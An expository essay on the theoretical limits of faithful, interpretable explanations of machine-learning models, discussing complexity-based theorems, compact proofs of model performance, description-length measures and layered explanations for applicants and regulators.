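Rao's main theorem is that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a small constant, g must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

The theorem guarantees only one error, which might be on a form that nobody would submit. It also compares the explanation with K(f), not with the size of the network's file, so a network with a million parameters counts as simple if it plays tic-tac-toe by three rules. The theorem therefore supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", but only for models whose behaviour is complex, and nobody can calculate K(f) to identify them.

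Rao also argues that a local explanation, which has to hold only near one input, can be much simpler than a global one. For example, a refused applicant who filled in the ten-question form may want to know what would happen if she changed any one answer. The decisions for her own form and the ten variants take at most 11 bits to list. Covering every change to one or two answers takes up to 56 bits, and covering every possible form takes up to 1,024. She can use the 11-bit list to find which single change would get her the loan, but it doesn't cover most other applicants.

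The length of a faithful explanation also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose a model's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and its output never changes faster than its inputs do. Rao describes such a model by dividing the range of each input into equal intervals and recording one output for each combination of intervals. Keeping this description within 0.1 of the model everywhere takes 64 combinations for two inputs and about a trillion for ten.

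This is the length of one kind of description, and other kinds can be shorter. For example, if the model just averages its ten inputs, one line is enough. Some functions of this kind need enormous descriptions, but Rao's attempt to prove that the growth is unavoidable fails. As stated, the theorem would apply even to a model that always gives the same output, which can be described perfectly in a few bits.

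### An explanation as part of a code

Suzuki and Wang make a more ambitious argument that relates an explanation's length to the model's performance. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about input scores, it applies to every kind of explanation.

They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. Suppose we have such an explanation for one question x, and we want to send someone a good answer y. The argument has three steps:

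1. Using the explanation, the recipient works out the probability Q(y | x) that the model gives to each possible answer.
2. A standard method of coding gives likely answers short codes and unlikely ones long codes, of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits each. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10.
3. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together reproduce y. Their combined length cannot be less than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

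If the explanation is B bits long, averaging over many questions and good answers gives

E[B + 2 log₂(B + 1)] + E[−log₂ Q(y | x)] ≥ E[C(y | x)] + c.

The second average is the expected log-perplexity, which is low when the model gives good answers a high probability. The small logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends. The constant c does not depend on the model, the question or the answer.

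If good answers are complex and the model predicts them well, a faithful explanation of the model has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model cannot perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

### How much the inequality demands

The inequality is valid, but it sets only a small minimum length for explanations of ordinary-length answers. A program can always produce an answer y by storing it in full and printing it, so C(y | x) cannot be much greater than the length of y. At 4.6 letters per word, plus a space, and 7 bits per character, a 500-word answer takes 19,600 bits. The minimum length for an explanation of that answer is therefore never much more than about 500 words, which takes two minutes to read.

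The log-perplexity usually reduces this further, because most questions have many good answers and even an excellent model cannot predict which one a person would write. This makes the codes longer, so the explanation has less to account for. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality places no limit on the explanation if the answers' complexity is replaced by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are on average.

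They show that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, using a task with only one correct output, a long random string. A perfect model gives this string a probability of 1, so its log-perplexity is zero, but the explanation must contain the whole string. The example is correct, though even here the explanation is only about as long as the output.

Suzuki and Wang apply their result to text and image generation. Images make a stronger case for long explanations, because an uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits, equivalent to 160,000 words. But the inequality could require an explanation that long only if the prompt determined nearly every pixel and the pixels followed no simple pattern. A prompt such as "a cat on a sofa" does not determine the pixels that closely, because many different pictures would satisfy it.

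The paper gives no estimate of the complexity of either task, and says that calculating one is practically impossible. Its evidence that the tasks are complex is that programs generated text badly until large language models arrived. Suzuki and Wang call it a hypothesis that no short program can do these tasks well.

The constant c is another weakness. The proof subtracts three times the length of the interpreter from the right-hand side. If explanations are in English, the interpreter has to turn them into exact probabilities, and a program that could do this might be as large as a language model. The right-hand side would then be negative for any answer of realistic length, and the inequality would hold trivially. A formal language could have a much shorter interpreter, but fewer people could read the explanations.

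The argument is much stronger when applied to many questions at once. Suppose a model has memorised a million seven-digit telephone numbers that follow no pattern. For one name, the inequality requires at most about 23 bits of explanation. The correct answer for all the names together contains about 23 million bits. A completely faithful explanation of the whole model has to contain all the numbers, so it must be about that long, or roughly 600,000 words. Language models store many unrelated facts, so Suzuki and Wang are probably right that a complete explanation of such a model would be too long to read.

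### Long explanations that people can use

Even so, people can understand a model without reading everything in its explanation. "It finds the name in this directory and gives the number beside it" would explain the telephone model very well, although nobody would read the whole directory.

Suzuki and Wang consider the related objection that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular. They reply that a regular explanation would have a short equivalent, just as a one-line program can replace a million repetitions of "01". Their reply doesn't apply to the directory, whose numbers have no pattern that would allow a shorter version. An explanation has to be short if a person must read or remember all of it, but not if she can look up the part she needs.

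Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI will never be completely faithful, and that researchers should aim to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao similarly argues that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error together, and suggests that some proposals implicitly require all three.

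The advice to explain what matters is sensible, but the theorems don't justify companies giving bad explanations. Suzuki and Wang's "complete faithfulness" requires an explanation to be both faithful and complete, and an explanation can be faithful without being complete. The explanation given to the Austrian customer was misleading about the few facts it did cover. The Court of Justice suggested telling her something closer to the 11-bit list than to the full table.

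### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The theorems concern the shortest description in principle. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested in practice whether understanding a model lets us say something reliable about it more briefly. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one attention layer and no MLPs. Their task was to output the largest of K numbers.

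Suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. There are then 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works.

A mechanistic explanation can provide a shortcut. If the model works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it to the output, a program can compare the attention to each number with the attention to every other. That takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, plus a check that the copying works. The program uses the worst case for anything it has not checked, and calculates an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy will be lower, possibly too low to be useful.

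Gross and colleagues tried several proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, where length is the computation needed to check a proof. They also found they could use the guaranteed accuracy to grade an explanation's faithfulness. Unlike most patching experiments, this test covers every possible input.

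The main obstacle to a short proof was "compounding structureless errors." A trained network never follows a tidy rule exactly, and its deviations have no pattern that would allow a short description. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and there are 64 deviations of up to 0.1 points each. If their directions are random, they will typically add up to less than 1 point, which is too little to change the answer. But a short proof has to allow for all 64 pushing against the correct answer, which could add up to 6.4 points and change it. The model may therefore be right almost every time even though the short proof cannot guarantee it.

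The researchers suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which would weaken the guarantee. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing new about the models from their proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on the method, presents the method as a way to test any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. No one has yet shown that it can work on a model as large as the ones people use.

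### Counting the bits in a diagram

Compact proofs measure computation. Gauderis and colleagues instead count the bits in the explanation itself. Their compositional description length has three parts:

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation).

The wiring is the diagram of how the components connect. The second term is the total number of bits needed to specify what each component computes, and the third is the number needed to relate the components to concepts a person understands. The shortest explanation can be no longer than the sum of the terms, so the result can show that a reasonably short explanation exists, but not that one doesn't. Rao's result and Suzuki and Wang's work in the opposite direction.

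Gauderis and colleagues require each component's description to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance can be limited to inputs that matter for the task. Without this requirement, an explanation could just call every component "a mathematical function" and be very short.

Their worked example is a classifier with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram:

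| Description of the classifier | Parameters | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large component | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour components, with a shared input | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The same, but with the shared input removed from the colour component | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest and also the easiest to follow, because the colour component no longer depends on anything used to recognise the animal. However, these totals leave out the third term, the number of bits needed to explain what the components mean. A division into components that saves 300 bits is a poor one if the new components take 400 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues use this comparison to judge whether a new division is an improvement, but nobody has a good way to measure the third term, which depends on the reader.

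They prove that shortening the first two terms always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret. This is almost circular, because choosing such a code requires already knowing which components are easier to interpret. In practice, researchers use substitutes for interpretability, such as having few active components, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they divide up a model's weights.

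### Explanations in layers

If a complete explanation is too long to read, its author can arrange it so that nobody has to read it all. Programmers and lawyers already read large programs and legal codes this way, starting from an overview and reading further only where they need to. In Gauderis and colleagues' framework, a reader can similarly expand some components of a network while leaving others as single boxes, and can combine the explanations of individual components by following the diagram.

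Suppose an explanation of the bank's network is divided into 300-word pages. The first page refers to ten more detailed pages, each of which refers to another ten, down to a fourth level. The explanation has 1,111 pages and would take about 23 hours to read, but someone who follows one path from top to bottom reads four pages in about five minutes. None of the theorems rules this out, because the complete text is still long.

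The reader does, however, rely on the upper pages to find the right branch. If each of the three choices on her path has a 95% chance of being right, she will reach the right page only 86% of the time. The method also works badly if the components interact a lot, because she has to keep opening other branches to understand the one she started with.

A program could also generate each page only when someone asks for it. Suzuki and Wang's inequality still applies, because it covers each question separately, but its requirement is weakest in this case. The greater risk is inconsistency. One applicant might read that self-employment made no difference, and another that it was decisive. Both statements could be true, or one could be false, but neither applicant would think to ask, because neither would see the other's explanation.

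Some questions also concern the whole model. An applicant needs only the branch that covers her case, but a regulator who wants to know whether a postcode ever changes a decision would have to check all 1,000 pages at the bottom level. A program could check them instead, as in a compact proof, but only if they were written in a language more precise than ordinary English.
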